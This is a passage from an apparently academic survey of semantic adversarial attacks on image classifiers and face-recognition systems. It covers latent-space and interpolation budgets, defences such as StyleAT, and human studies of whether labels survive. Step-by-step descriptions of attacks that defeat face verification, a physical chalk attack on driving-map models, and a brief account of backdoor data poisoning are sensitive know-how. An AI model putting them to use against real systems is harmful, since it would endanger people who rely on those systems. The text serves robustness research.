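Gowal and colleagues used StyleGAN, a generator whose codes act at successive levels of detail. In faces, the coarse codes set features such as pose, and the fine codes mainly set the colour scheme. They assumed that the fine codes do not affect the label. For each training image, they draw new fine codes at random, then adjust them by gradient ascent to mislead the classifier, moving each number by at most 0.03. They try up to five random starts. The 0.03 limit defines a small norm ball in latent space around each start, but most of the variation comes from the random starts themselves.

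On CelebA, a smile classifier trained this way had 92.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.2% after ordinary training. Accuracy also rose on the three other attributes tested, whereas pixel-norm adversarial training lowered it on those three.

AdvMix's search for the worst codes helped most when the generator rarely produced the changes that mattered. In one experiment with coloured digits, 99.9% of the generator's training images were red. A simple classifier trained with random fine codes had 53.6% accuracy on digits of all three colours, and one trained with AdvMix had 85.0%. When the generator's training images were split equally among the colours, random codes did slightly better (88.6% against 85.1%).

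The split is plausible for a smile classifier, but it would fail for a hair-colour classifier, because the fine codes would change the hair colour itself. Gowal and colleagues concede that a suitable split is rarely available, since people often do not know which variations should affect the label.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learned the allowed changes from examples instead. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a generator that takes the original image and a code as inputs, on pairs such as the same room under two kinds of lighting. The attacker may use any code within an L2 ball. The code describes a change to the image rather than the whole image, so the ball should mostly contain changes like those in the examples. Whether these changes preserve the image's label depends on the examples and on how closely the generator's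 changes resemble them.

### BoundStyle

In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply a plain latent budget to face recognition. The systems they attack compare a new photograph with one already on file and accept the match if the two are similar enough. The true class is therefore the person's identity, and the attacker wants the system to reject a genuine match. Their attack, BoundStyle, resembles PGD but searches the latent space of StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN.

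1. Invert the photograph, and fine-tune the generator so that it reproduces this face accurately and can still edit it.
2. Choose a random δ with an L2 norm of at most β.
3. Generate the edited face and measure its similarity to the photograph on file.
4. Change δ in the direction that lowers the similarity.
5. If δ is now longer than β, shrink it to length β. Return to step 3.

In symbols, with g the gradient of the similarity, steps 4 and 5 are

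δ ← δ − α · g / ‖g‖∞, then δ ← β · δ / ‖δ‖₂ if ‖δ‖₂ > β

Shapira and colleagues set the step size α equal to β. Dividing g by its largest entry gives a vector of L2 length at least 1, so every step is at least β long and will nearly always leave the ball. After most steps, the attack is therefore on the surface of the ball, where the edits are as large as the budget allows.

The attack takes 30 steps and about 8 seconds per image. DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack of this kind, takes about 79 seconds. It changes the latent code of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages.

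The tests used seven face-recognition models and pairs of photographs of the same person, with 216 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and 156 from VGG-Face. The researchers set each model's threshold so that the model would wrongly accept 1% of unaltered pairs of different people. Before any attack, every model accepted at least 97% of the same-person pairs.

### Training on latent edits

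StyleAT is adversarial training with BoundStyle as the attack. It fine-tunes an existing model on clean faces, BoundStyle edits, and BoundStyle edits with added pixel perturbations of up to 24/255. The loss falls when a face lies closer to another photograph of the same person than to the most similar stranger in the batch. To save time, the training attack takes only three steps, at β = 3. Even so, inverting the 52,269 training pairs and fine-tuning the generator took about nine GPU-days, and each model then trained for four days on eight GPUs.

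The table gives the percentage of genuine pairs accepted when the attacker has full access to the model and its defence. ResNet and RepVGG are the two architectures the researchers retrained. The last column is for DiffPrivate, which was not used in training, at its largest budget of 6.

| Dataset and model | Defence | Clean | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | DiffPrivate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, ResNet | None | 99.1 | 93.5 | 70.8 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
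| LFW, ResNet | StyleAT | 99.5 | 97.7 | 84.3 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| LFW, RepVGG | None | 99.1 | 92.6 | 69.4 | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| LFW, RepVGG | StyleAT | 99.5 | 97.2 | 84.7 | 54.3 | 50.0 |
| VGG-Face, ResNet | None | 100.0 | 84.0 | 59.6 | 34.6 | 17.4 |
| VGG-Face, ResNet | StyleAT | 100.0 | 88.5 | 65.4 | 35.3 | 18.1 |
| VGG-Face, RepVGG | None | 100.0 | 80.8 | 60.3 | 32.0 | 17.4 |
| VGG-Face, RepVGG | StyleAT | 99.4 | 89.1 | 69.9 | 35.7 | 20.6 |

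On LFW, StyleAT adds 11 to 14 points at β = 3 and does not reduce clean accuracy. On VGG-Face it adds only 1 to 4 points at that budget, and the confidence intervals with and without the defence overlap at every budget. An earlier defence, trained on faces with adversarial patches, matched StyleAT against DiffPrivate at some budgets, but against BoundStyle it did up to 6 points worse than no defence.

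StyleAT's gains are much larger when the attacker is unaware of it and designs the edits for the original model. In that setting, RepVGG's acceptance rate on LFW under DiffPrivate rises from 38.0% to 88.9%. But this partly measures whether old edits still work on a retrained model, so the white-box figures are the better guide to robustness.

### People and models at the same budgets

Shapira and colleagues also asked 181 people to judge pairs of faces from the two collections as "same" or "different". The table gives their accuracy and the average for the seven undefended models, in per cent. The correct answer for the edited faces is always "same".

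| Images | People | Models, LFW | Models, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | about 85 | 99 | 99 |
| β = 1 | 64.8 | 93 | 81 |
| β = 1.5 | 57.3 | 86 | 73 |
| β = 2 | 48.2 | 74 | 60 |
| β = 3 | 33.2 | 46 | 37 |

The robustness test counts every rejection as a model error, because the photographs originally showed the same person. At β = 3, though, two thirds of the human answers were also rejections, so some of the models' rejections may be correct.

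We can't tell from these averages how many of the models' errors fall on pairs that people also rejected. The models rejected fewer pairs than people did at every budget, so all of their errors could fall on those pairs, or many could fall on faces that people still recognised. Only an image-by-image comparison would settle this. Until someone makes one, 46% at β = 3 is a measure of stability, and the models' real error rate could be far lower than 54%.

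The uncertainty matters even more for training. StyleAT trains at β = 3 and labels every edited face as the original person. If many of those faces now look like other people, the model would be learning to accept other people as the original person, an invariance failure like those in the digit classifiers of Tramèr and colleagues. The 1% limit on false acceptances doesn't rule this out, because the researchers set it using unaltered photographs. A direct test would measure how often the retrained model accepts edited faces that people no longer recognise as the original person.

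Shapira and colleagues describe β = 3 as a stress test and cite the drop in human accuracy as their reason for not going higher. Smaller budgets are less likely to make the labels wrong, but they also produce weaker attacks. At β = 1, the undefended models still accept 93% of the LFW pairs.

The human and model columns are not strictly comparable. The models had a fixed threshold, while each person decided how much resemblance was enough, and a more lenient group would have scored higher on the edited pairs. People also saw the two collections mixed together, while the model results are separate for each. People missed about 15% of the unaltered pairs, so some of their errors on the edited pairs reflect the difficulty of comparing unfamiliar faces. The study did not include faces that had been through inversion without an edit, so part of the drop at β = 1 may come from the reconstruction.

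Measuring each group against its own accuracy on unaltered faces removes some of these differences. At β = 3, people's accuracy had fallen by about 52 points, and the models' by 53 on LFW and 62 on VGG-Face. On LFW, edits designed to fool the models therefore reduced people's accuracy about as much as the models'.

### Pixel noise inside a latent budget

Some generators can reproduce the faint noise of ordinary attacks, which a latent budget is supposed to exclude. In many diffusion models, the latent code is a small grid, and each cell encodes one patch of the picture in some detail. An attacker can therefore use part of the budget to add fine texture that nobody notices.

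Shapira and colleagues have good evidence that DiffPrivate relies partly on fine detail. JPEG compression, blurring and similar filters, which remove fine detail but leave a person's age, pose and expression intact, raised accuracy by up to 31.5 points under DiffPrivate but by at most 6 under BoundStyle. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model clean it up, raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate and slightly lowered it against BoundStyle. Including pixel attacks in StyleAT's training added up to 9.3 points against DiffPrivate but changed accuracy against BoundStyle by only about a point in either direction.

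The two methods' changes also differed in spatial frequency, where low frequencies describe broad shapes and shading and high frequencies describe fine detail. More than 90% of the energy in BoundStyle's changes lay within a radius of about 15 from the lowest frequency, compared with a radius of about 30 for DiffPrivate. If part of DiffPrivate's success comes from fine noise, a robustness score against DiffPrivate is partly a pixel-norm score, even though the budget is stated in latent units.

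The same frequency and filter tests are less convincing as proof that BoundStyle changes only meaning, because a smooth distortion can evidently pass them without being a meaningful edit. The attack of Shaar and colleagues also works on a latent code, with a penalty for pixel changes above 16/255, but it doesn't aim to change any attribute of the scene. Its changes are mostly low-frequency, and 63.9% of the edits designed for one common network still succeeded after filtering with DiffPure, compared with 35.5% for the best rival attack. Yet people could see that something was wrong with the images. In a small study, eight participants judged 19.0% of them to be unmodified, compared with 91.5% of clean photographs and 19.2% of images from one of the pixel attacks.

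Better evidence for BoundStyle comes from the directions in which its edits varied most. Shapira and colleagues computed these directions and looked at the faces that moved furthest along each. The first direction made people look older, the third made them look younger and the fourth turned the head. This evidence still depends on how the researchers interpreted a few extreme examples per direction.

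An attack built with a diffusion model can rely on visible features of a scene instead of hidden noise. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) searched the latent space of a driving-scene generator for shadows, wet patches and road textures that make a car's mapping system miss the edge of the road. Three filters restored only 19–36% of the detections lost to this attack, compared with 54–81% for a pixel attack. The team then copied the outlines of some patterns in chalk on a closed road. These copies were too rough to preserve fine pixel noise, but the system still made the predicted kind of error.

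Here the true class is the road layout, and Wang and colleagues preserve it by giving the generator the correct layout as an extra input. Label preservation then depends on how closely the generator's output matches that layout, as well as on the size of the latent change.

### A distribution in place of a distance

The budget can also be a probability distribution over images. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, describe an attack as drawing samples from a product of two distributions:

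p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′)

The first factor, p_vic, is high for images to which the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. The second, p_dis, is high for images that resemble the original x. If resemblance means squared L2 distance, then

p_dis(x′) ∝ exp(−c₁ ‖x′ − x‖²)

which is a Gaussian centred on x, with a width set by the constant c₁. An ordinary L2 penalty thus amounts to assuming that the images with the same meaning as x form a round cloud around it. Zhang and colleagues replace this cloud with a generative model fitted around the original.

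They fit it in two ways. For an MNIST digit, they shift, rotate and warp the original many times and train a model on the results. Whoever picks these transformations decides what counts as the same digit. For a photograph, they fine-tune a diffusion model on that single image and rely on its earlier training to supply plausible variations. The attack then generates a new image, nudging it towards the wrong label at each stage of noise removal. A constant c sets the strength of the nudges.

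This makes the budget soft. No fixed limit β applies to every image, and a strong enough influence from the classifier can produce an image that is very unlikely under p_dis.

The MNIST experiment compares attacks in an unusually sensible way, by holding label preservation roughly equal instead of any norm. Zhang and colleagues adjusted each attack until about 90% of its images still showed the original digit, and five people labelled the 1,800 images from each attack. The labellers gave the original label to 92.6% of the new attack's images and 88.4% of PGD's. Against a certified defence, the new attack succeeded 39.2% of the time and PGD 10.7%. The new attack also succeeded every time against the network it was designed to fool, but only because the program discarded failed attempts.

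People saw an original ImageNet photograph beside its altered version and had to pick out the altered one. They were wrong 31.2% of the time at c = 5 and 25.4% at c = 20, where guessing would give 50%. For four attacks that change colours, they were wrong at most 16.9% of the time. The new attack is therefore harder to notice, but nobody asked people what the altered photographs showed, so this is evidence only of imperceptibility.

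In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) fit the distribution to a whole concept, such as one particular corgi. They start with five or six photographs of the dog, generate 30 more in other poses and places, and fine-tune a diffusion model on all of them. An allowed image is then any plausible picture of that corgi.

The test covered 26 concepts and 30 target labels, or 780 images per method. The concept attack produced the chosen wrong label 97.8% of the time, against 59.2% for the version fitted to a single photograph. A wider budget should help the attacker, and the paper proves that, under a mild condition, a more spread-out p_dis lies closer to p_vic. More surprisingly, the concept attack's images also scored higher for similarity to the original in a user study, at 0.97 or 0.88 depending on how the program chose among ten candidates, compared with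 0.80 for the single-photograph version. The attacker probably no longer has to distort a given picture, since another pose or background may already confuse the classifier.

The set of photographs now determines the budget. If some of the 30 generated pictures show a slightly different dog, the distribution will include that dog too, and readers won't be able to tell from the numbers in the attack's settings.

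### Latent noise and edits to named concepts

A latent direction rarely has a name, but some generators have an internal layer whose entries stand for attributes that people can name. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use such generators to compare two budgets. One caps the L2 norm of noise added to the latent code. The other caps the number of attributes that switch between present and absent, which gives limits that are easy to understand, such as "at most two attributes".

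They applied both budgets to an ordinary classifier and to a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the attributes in an image and then uses only those to predict the class. When generated bird images were changed at random, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the ordinary one under both budgets, but only the difference at five changed attributes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When a program searched for the worst changes, the bottleneck model was more robust than the ordinary one under the latent budget but less robust under the attribute budget. Anyone claiming that one of these models is more robust therefore has to specify the space in which the change is measured as well as its size.

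Zhang and colleagues also computed certificates in both spaces by randomized smoothing. The latent version adds Gaussian noise to the code and certifies an L2 radius. The attribute version flips each attribute with a fixed probability and certifies a number of flips. On the birds, the ordinary classifier's certified radius was generally larger than the bottleneck model's in latent space and was similar or larger in attribute space.

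These measurements are of little use for judging correctness. The reference label is whatever the two models agreed on before the change, and any later change of answer counts as instability. But attributes often distinguish one bird species from another. If a program changes five of a bird's 15 attributes, the picture may well show another species, and a model that changes its answer may be right. The attribute budget is easy to interpret because it counts changes in content, but this also makes it a poor guarantee that the class has stayed the same.

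### The units of a latent budget

The number β has meaning only relative to a particular generator. For any generator G, a second generator defined by G′(u) = G(u/10) produces exactly the same pictures but needs codes ten times as large, so a budget of 3 for G becomes a budget of 30 for G′. Real generators differ in more complicated ways, and no single factor converts budgets between them.

In the face study, people recognised 33.2% of the faces edited with BoundStyle at a latent norm of 3, and 67.2% of those edited with DiffPrivate at the same norm. DiffPrivate needed a norm of 6 to reduce recognition to 47.0%, about the rate BoundStyle reached at 2. Equal increases in DiffPrivate's norm also had unequal effects. Recognition fell by 12 points between 3 and 4 but was almost the same at 4 and 5 (54.9% and 54.5%). None of these norms can be compared with the cap of 11.5 that Reznik and colleagues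 placed on their generator's random input.

Converting β into a pixel cap doesn't work either. Shaar and colleagues point out that clipping a latent code doesn't correspond in any principled way to an L-infinity limit on the image, so they apply their penalty after decoding. Even within one generator, the same β can allow a large change to one photograph and a small change to another, because J varies between codes. BoundStyle adds to this variation by fine-tuning the generator to reproduce each face.

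Counting attributes gives the budget a readable unit, but the size of that unit depends on the attribute list. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested a ten-class task with lists of 27 and 36 attributes. The largest number of attribute flips changed the ordinary classifier's answer 9.4% of the time with 27 attributes and 2.7% of the time with 36.

Researchers can make latent budgets comparable across generators by reporting each one with the share of people who still give the original label, which the MNIST experiment fixed at about 90%. They would have to measure that share again for each generator, dataset and attack. By the 90% standard, even BoundStyle's smallest tested budget, β = 1, looks too large, since people's accuracy was already 20 points lower than on unaltered faces.

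## What does an interpolation weight measure when it serves as the budget?

An attacker with a generative model can also pick a second image, the target, and move the source image's representation part of the way towards the target's. The representation can be a latent code, a set of internal features or the pixels themselves. The interpolation weight w is the fraction of the distance covered, from 0 at the source to 1 at the target, and the budget caps it, for example at 0.2. Unlike the latent budget β, w doesn't depend on the scale of the generator's codes, since multiplying every code by ten leaves it unchanged. But the distance from source to target varies between pairs of images, so the same w can correspond to changes of different sizes.

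Linear interpolation follows the straight line between two codes:

z(w) = (1 − w) z₀ + w z₁

The attacker moves a distance of w‖z₁ − z₀‖. A weight of 0.2 is therefore a move of 2 units when the endpoints are 10 units apart, and 10 units when they are 50 apart.

Many generators expect codes of roughly the same length, which lie near the surface of a sphere, and a straight line between two such codes cuts through the inside. Spherical interpolation stays on the surface. For two codes of equal length with an angle Ω between them,

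z(w) = [sin((1 − w)Ω) / sin Ω] z₀ + [sin(wΩ) / sin Ω] z₁

which turns the source code through an angle of wΩ. A weight of 0.2 turns it by 18 degrees if the endpoints are 90 degrees apart, but by only 6 degrees if they are 30 apart. The formula matters too. At a weight of 0.2 and endpoints 90 degrees apart, linear interpolation turns the code by about 14 degrees and also shortens it by 18%.

The angle between endpoints varies least when the endpoints are random. *Sphere Encoder 2* (Yue, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator whose codes have 98,304 entries. In so many dimensions, two random codes are almost always within a degree of perpendicular, so equal weights mean nearly equal angles. But equal angles don't produce equal visible changes. When Yue and colleagues rotated the codes of flower photographs towards random codes, the pictures changed little up to about 70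 degrees, a weight of 0.78. Beyond that, their structure and style changed, and at 90 degrees, a weight of 1, nothing of the original photograph was left. The change begins at 70 degrees because the researchers trained the generator to reproduce its input below that angle and to generate new content above it. The generator also receives the class as a separate input, so even a weight of 1 should produce a flower of the same class.

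A cap on the interpolation weight w limits the attacker only if the threat model also restricts the target code z₁, for instance to the codes of real photographs. If z₁ can be any code, an attacker with a linear weight of 0.2 can reach any code y by setting z₁ = z₀ + 5(y − z₀), a point in the same direction as y but five times as far from z₀. Every image the generator can produce is then within the budget.

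### How published attacks use the weight

No benchmark caps the interpolation weight w the way RobustBench caps epsilon at 8/255, and published attacks that interpolate mostly use the weight for something other than a budget.

Schneider and Apruzzese (2022), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks*, mix a picture of a digit or a piece of clothing with a target picture from another class. Their program searches for the weight that brings the result as close to the target as possible without exceeding a cap η on the pixel distance from the original. If the mixing happens directly in pixels, that weight is

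w = η / ‖x₁ − x₀‖

The clothing cap of 15 gives a weight of 0.5 when the endpoints are 30 apart and 0.25 when they are 60 apart. It fixes the distance and lets the weight vary, which is the reverse of a weight budget.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) comes closer to using an interpolation weight as a budget. In a backdoor attack, someone plants images with a small pattern in a model's training data so that the trained model gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. In this paper, the planted images have to look correctly labelled to a person but be hard to classify without the pattern. One method moves each image towards another class in a generator's latent space by a constant weight τ, and another adds a pixel perturbation capped at ε. Both τ and ε are meant to keep the change small enough for the original label to fit. But they are chosen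 to get the images past people who inspect the training data, so τ is not a scale for comparing models.

Papers differ on which end of the interpolation is 0. Schneider and Apruzzese give the original image a weight of 1. So does Turner and colleagues' formula, but in their example of a frog turning into a horse, the caption puts the frog at 0. A reported weight of 0.2 could therefore mean either a fifth or four fifths of the way from the original image to the other.

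### Moving towards an edited copy

If the target is an edited copy of the source, such as the same person with blond hair, both images have the same true class, and we expect the images between them to have it too. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) bases an attack on this idea. Like BoundStyle, it targets systems that compare two photographs of faces, but here the attacker starts with a photograph of one person and wants the system to accept it as a specific other person.

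The attack uses StarGAN, an image-editing network that takes a photograph and a list of attributes.

1. Run StarGAN once with the person's real attributes and once with a single attribute changed, and save its internal features from each run as f₀ and f₁.
2. Mix the two sets of features, with a separate weight for every entry.
3. Turn the mixture into an image and measure how far the system places it from the other person's photograph.
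4. Adjust the weights to reduce that distance, with a penalty for large differences between neighbouring weights. Return to step 2.

With W for the full set of weights and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the mixture is

f(W) = (1 − W) ⊙ f₀ + W ⊙ f₁, with every entry of W between 0 and 1

(The paper's own β is 1 − W.)

Qiu and colleagues also tried a single weight, applied to the changed attribute. They set the verification system to wrongly accept one in a thousand pairs of strangers and tested 1,280 faces, with 17 possible edits for each. The attack succeeded on one face (0.08%) with the single weight and on all of them with separate weights. Qiu and colleagues report that the endpoints themselves, the edited copies, fooled the system for at most 0.31% of faces, even with all 17 edits to choose from.

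The difference arises because separate weights give the attacker more freedom. If the two sets of features are opposite corners of a box, a single weight confines the attacker to the diagonal between them, while separate weights allow any point in the box. The feature layer has 512 × 28 × 28 = 401,408 entries and the photograph has only 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 colour values, so with separate weights the attacker adjusts more than ten times as many numbers as in a pixel attack. Most of the mixtures in the box don't correspond to any edit that StarGAN would make.

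The size of the edit limits this attack, since the weights can take any value from 0 to 1. The weight has no effect wherever f₀ and f₁ are equal, which probably explains why some attributes worked better than others. When the system was set to accept only one in ten thousand pairs of strangers, edits that opened the mouth slightly or arched the eyebrows succeeded less than half the time. Edits to the whole face, such as paler skin, lost much less of their effect. The same range of weights thus let the attacker change the image more with some edits than with others.

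It is also unclear whether the attacked faces still show the original person. Qiu and colleagues chose attributes that should not affect identity, such as expression and hair colour. That is a good argument that the endpoints preserve identity, but it gives little support for the same claim about mixtures made with hundreds of thousands of weights, all adjusted so that the system rates the face as similar to someone else's.

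Their human study doesn't settle this because it measured image quality, not label preservation. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, 77 people saw an original photograph and an attacked copy for two seconds and then chose the more reasonable-looking one. They gave 2,620 answers, but nobody asked them whether the two photographs showed the same person. At the strictest setting, they chose the SemanticAdv image in 39.1% of trials, compared with 30.3% for a pixel attack, where 50% would mean that the attacked copy and the original looked equally good. At the loosest setting, the SemanticAdv figure was 45.4%.

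The attack also transferred to commercial systems that the researchers could not inspect. On the face-verification service Face++, images made at the strictest setting succeeded 67.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel attack. Applying an ordinary pixel attack to the edited photograph instead of mixing features succeeded only 47.5% of the time, so mixing features raised the success rate above what editing plus pixel noise achieved. If some of the attacked faces had come to resemble the other person, though, this would also help explain why independent systems accepted them.

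In a small test with photographs of ten people, a model adversarially trained against pixel changes of 8/255 had 46.7% accuracy under PGD and 10% under SemanticAdv, which is no better than guessing.

### Moving towards another class

If the target belongs to another class, as when a picture of a burger is interpolated toward a banana, the picture stops belonging to the original class at some weight w*. That weight depends on the pair, so a single cap on the weight for all pairs raises the same dilemma that Tramèr and colleagues described for a single ε. Projected Displacement, the pixel-based distance of Muthukumar and colleagues, in effect sets w* to 0.5 for every pair.

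Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, use a weight to approach the boundary between two classes on purpose. They observe that photographs which classifiers misread often contain features of the wrong class, and they try to generate such pictures. The attack uses Stable Diffusion to create a picture of the true class from noise in 200 steps, and at each step it combines two directions. One, v_A, leads towards pictures that match a prompt for the true class, such as "burger". The other, v_AB, leads towards pictures that match a prompt for both classes, such as "banana and burger". The combined direction is

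7.5 · [(1 − μ) v_A + μ v_AB]

where μ is a weight from 0 to 1. (The general formula allows a different multiplier for each direction, but every NatADiff run used 7.5 for both.) The attack also adds a push of strength s in the direction that raises the attacked classifier's score for "banana".

So μ interpolates between two steering directions, not two images. A μ of 0.2 doesn't mean the picture is a fifth of the way to a banana. Even μ = 1 steers toward a picture containing both objects.

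Collins and colleagues used μ = 0.2 in their main experiments. Their algorithm allows up to five attempts per image and can raise both μ and s after each failure, but the appendix lists an increment of zero for μ in every run, so μ stayed at 0.2. The attacker could still push harder by raising s. Against a ResNet-50 with a random wrong class as the target, s started at 50 and rose by 15 after each failure, to a maximum of 110.

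The researchers also varied μ while attacking a ResNet-50 with random wrong classes. The table shows the percentage of images that the ResNet-50 misclassified and the average percentage for eight other classifiers that the attack did not use.

| μ | ResNet-50 | Eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 95.2 | 46.7 |
| 0.1 | 95.4 | 48.2 |
| 0.2 | 96.9 | 51.8 |
| 0.3 | 97.4 | 55.4 |
| 0.4 | 98.5 | 60.9 |
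| 0.5 | 98.5 | 65.9 |

Attack success rises steadily with μ, but some of the gains at large values are probably not real. Collins and colleagues found that some pictures at those values contained objects of both classes and others had turned into the wrong class altogether, yet a "banana" answer for any of them counts as a successful attack. They chose 0.2 because they saw no such pictures at that value when they inspected the images by hand, and because those images were statistically the most similar to real photographs that classifiers misread. They noted that the best value seemed to differ between pairs of classes.

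They then checked the labels at μ = 0.2 with 22 people, who looked at 60 randomly chosen images and said whether each showed the true class, the wrong class or neither. The answers were 91% true class, 7% wrong class and 2% neither. This is direct evidence of label preservation, which SemanticAdv lacks, but the images came only from the ResNet-50 attack and from 148 easily recognised classes. The other 852 ImageNet classes include most of the dog breeds, where a small change can make the original label wrong. The question, as described, also had no option for an image that showed both classes. The study used only μ = 0.2, so it can't show how quickly human agreement falls at higher values.

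### What the transfer results owe to the weight

NatADiff's main advantage is that its images also fool classifiers other than the one they were made to fool. With a random wrong class as the target and μ = 0.2, eight other networks misclassified images made to fool a ResNet-50 51.8% of the time on average. With a similar class as the target, the figure was 64.3%. PGD reached 7.3%, barely above the 5.7% error rate on unattacked photographs. The strongest competing attack, which uses a diffusion model to change an existing photograph, reached 49.6%.

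Changed labels can't explain most of these misclassifications. Averaged over random and similar targets, the other networks misclassified about 58% of the images, while people rejected the true class in 9% of their answers. Even if all of those answers were about misclassified images, roughly half of all the images would still have been misclassified with their true class intact.

However, the weight itself contributed only a small part of the improvement. An earlier diffusion attack that relies on the classifier push alone had a transfer rate of 31.4% with random targets. NatADiff reached 46.7% at μ = 0 because it also changes how and when the push is applied. Raising μ to 0.2 added 5 points.

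Some of the errors may have nothing to do with the attack, since classifiers may misclassify many of Stable Diffusion's pictures even without one. In a test with 50 images and a much weaker initial push (s = 20), the attack succeeded against the ResNet-50 only 38% of the time, yet the other eight networks misclassified 33% of the images on average. The error rate on real photographs is therefore too low a baseline. A better one would be the error rate on pictures generated with both μ and s at zero.

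Holding μ at 0.2 did not keep the pictures natural in the attack on ViT-H, the largest classifier tested. Random targets transferred less well than similar ones for the other two attacked networks, but better for ViT-H (70.0% versus 66.0%). Collins and colleagues attribute this to visible damage in the images, which they say "artificially inflate[d]" the success rate. The generator had trouble making a plausible picture that ViT-H would put in an unrelated class, and the push, which started at 100 and rose by 50 after each failure, distorted the result. The human study did not include these images.

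### The path depends on the geometry

Linear and spherical interpolation are two of many ways to get from one code to another. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, by Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), compares several. A counterfactual explanation is a small, meaningful change to an image that would make a classifier give a different answer. To find one, the researchers look for the shortest path, or geodesic, between two images. Which path is shortest depends on how they measure distance.

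They measure it with the activations of a robust network. The method first places a row of codes between the two endpoints and generates an image from each. It then adjusts the codes in between to minimise

E = (T/2) Σ ‖h(G(zᵢ₊₁)) − h(G(zᵢ))‖²

where G is the generator, T is the number of steps along the path, and h(·) is a list of the robust network's activations, scaled so that large layers don't dominate. Because the differences are squared, one big jump costs more than several small ones, so the minimum spreads the change evenly over the path. Going from w = 0.2 to 0.3 then changes the activations about as much as going from 0.7 to 0.8. A straight line in latent space has no such property, and this makes a geodesic a better basis for a weight budget.

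Zaher and colleagues joined the same pairs of endpoints in four ways.

- The straight latent line passed through warped shapes, deformed textures and animals of no clear class.
- The shortest path in pixel distance blended features of both images in ways that did not fit together.
- The shortest path in an ordinary network's activations looked better, but parts of the picture faded, the lighting shifted and the class changed abruptly.
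- The shortest path in a robust network's activations changed smoothly.

So a weight of 0.5 can give four different images for the same two endpoints, and people might label them differently. The researchers based the comparison on example images and collected no human judgements.

Earlier evidence suggests that robust networks are better suited to this. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph until an ordinary network represented it almost exactly like a second, unrelated photograph, yet it still looked like the original. If the second photograph is the source, the altered one has a weight w of almost 0 in this representation, so a cap on w would not exclude it, even though it shows something completely different. With a robust network, matching the representation required a large visible change, and the result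 resembled the second photograph. Engstrom and colleagues also interpolated linearly between robust representations and searched for images that matched the points in between. These images were plausible and had none of the double exposure that comes from mixing pixels.

Even with a better geometry, the weight is only a fraction of the path's length. If one path has a perceptual length of 4 and another a length of 10, a weight of 0.2 covers 0.8 on the first and 2 on the second. Reporting the length alongside the weight would fix this, but the result would then depend on the network used to measure the length. A smooth path between classes also still crosses the class boundary, so an image that changes gradually from a cat to a dog stops showing a cat at some point.

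### Plotting accuracy beside human agreement

A path from one class to another can reveal both kinds of model error. Suppose the model and the people each change their answer once along the way. The images between the two changes are adversarial examples if the model changes first and invariance failures if the people change first. Accuracy measured against the original label counts the adversarial examples as errors but the invariance failures as correct answers. To tell the two apart, researchers need human labels all along the path.

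A sound test of a weight budget could work like this.

1. Before testing, fix the pairs of images, the interpolation formula or geometry, and which end is zero.
2. Generate images at regular weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The reconstructions at 0 form the baseline.
3. Record the model's answer for each image, and the share of people who give it the original label.
4. Plot both against the weight. Count the model as correct at a cap of w only if it is right at every tested weight up to w, since an attacker may stop anywhere below the cap.
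5. Set the cap at the largest weight up to which human agreement stays above a level chosen in advance, such as 90%.

If the model is right on 60% of images at a cap of 0.3, and people still give the original label 94% of the time at every weight up to that cap, most of the model's errors are probably real. If the model is right on 30% at a cap of 0.6 and human agreement with the original label has fallen to 35%, we can learn very little from the model's low accuracy. Averages can also hide class changes at low weights. Two similar dog breeds might become indistinguishable at 0.15, while a burger is still clearly recognizable at 0.5, so researchers should break down the human results by pair before setting a common cap.

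Neither of the main attacks has been tested in this way. NatADiff has model results for six values of μ but a human result for only one. SemanticAdv has no single weight to plot, although a budget could cap the largest entry of W so that no feature moves more than, say, 30% of the way to its edited value. Shapira and colleagues tested people and models at several budgets in their face study, but those budgets were latent norms.

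Collecting the human judgements for such a test takes a lot of work. With 200 pairs, 11 weights and five people per image, the test needs 11,000 judgements, and a different path between the endpoints needs a new set.

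## How do human studies test whether the true class survived?

Researchers can ask people three questions about an attacked image: what it shows, whether they notice a change, and whether it looks like a real photograph. An image can do well on one question and badly on another. People still recognize a horse with a green stripe across its back as a horse, but they notice the stripe. One extra stroke turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, and a reader who never saw the 1 notices nothing odd. A generated picture of another horse may keep the label and look like a photograph, but anyone who compares it with the original sees the difference.

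Only the first question tests label preservation, yet papers often answer it with evidence about the other two. A change that nobody can see preserves the label, and some studies measure how large a pixel budget can get before people notice the change. For example, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people whether images had been perturbed, and showed each picture unaltered and at L-infinity caps of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. But many semantic budgets deliberately allow changes that people notice, so they need a separate test of whether the label is preserved.

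### A definition in three parts

*SCOOTER*, a framework for testing attacks with human participants, formally defines an unrestricted adversarial example. It assumes that the original image x has exactly one correct label and that the model f classifies x correctly. The definition uses P_H(y | x), the share of people who give x the label y, and R_H(x), a person's rating of how real x looks. The attacker transforms x into x′ without a pixel-norm limit. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions.

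1. People's most common label stays the same: argmax P_H(y | x′) = argmax P_H(y | x).
2. The model disagrees with that label: f(x′) ≠ argmax P_H(y | x′).
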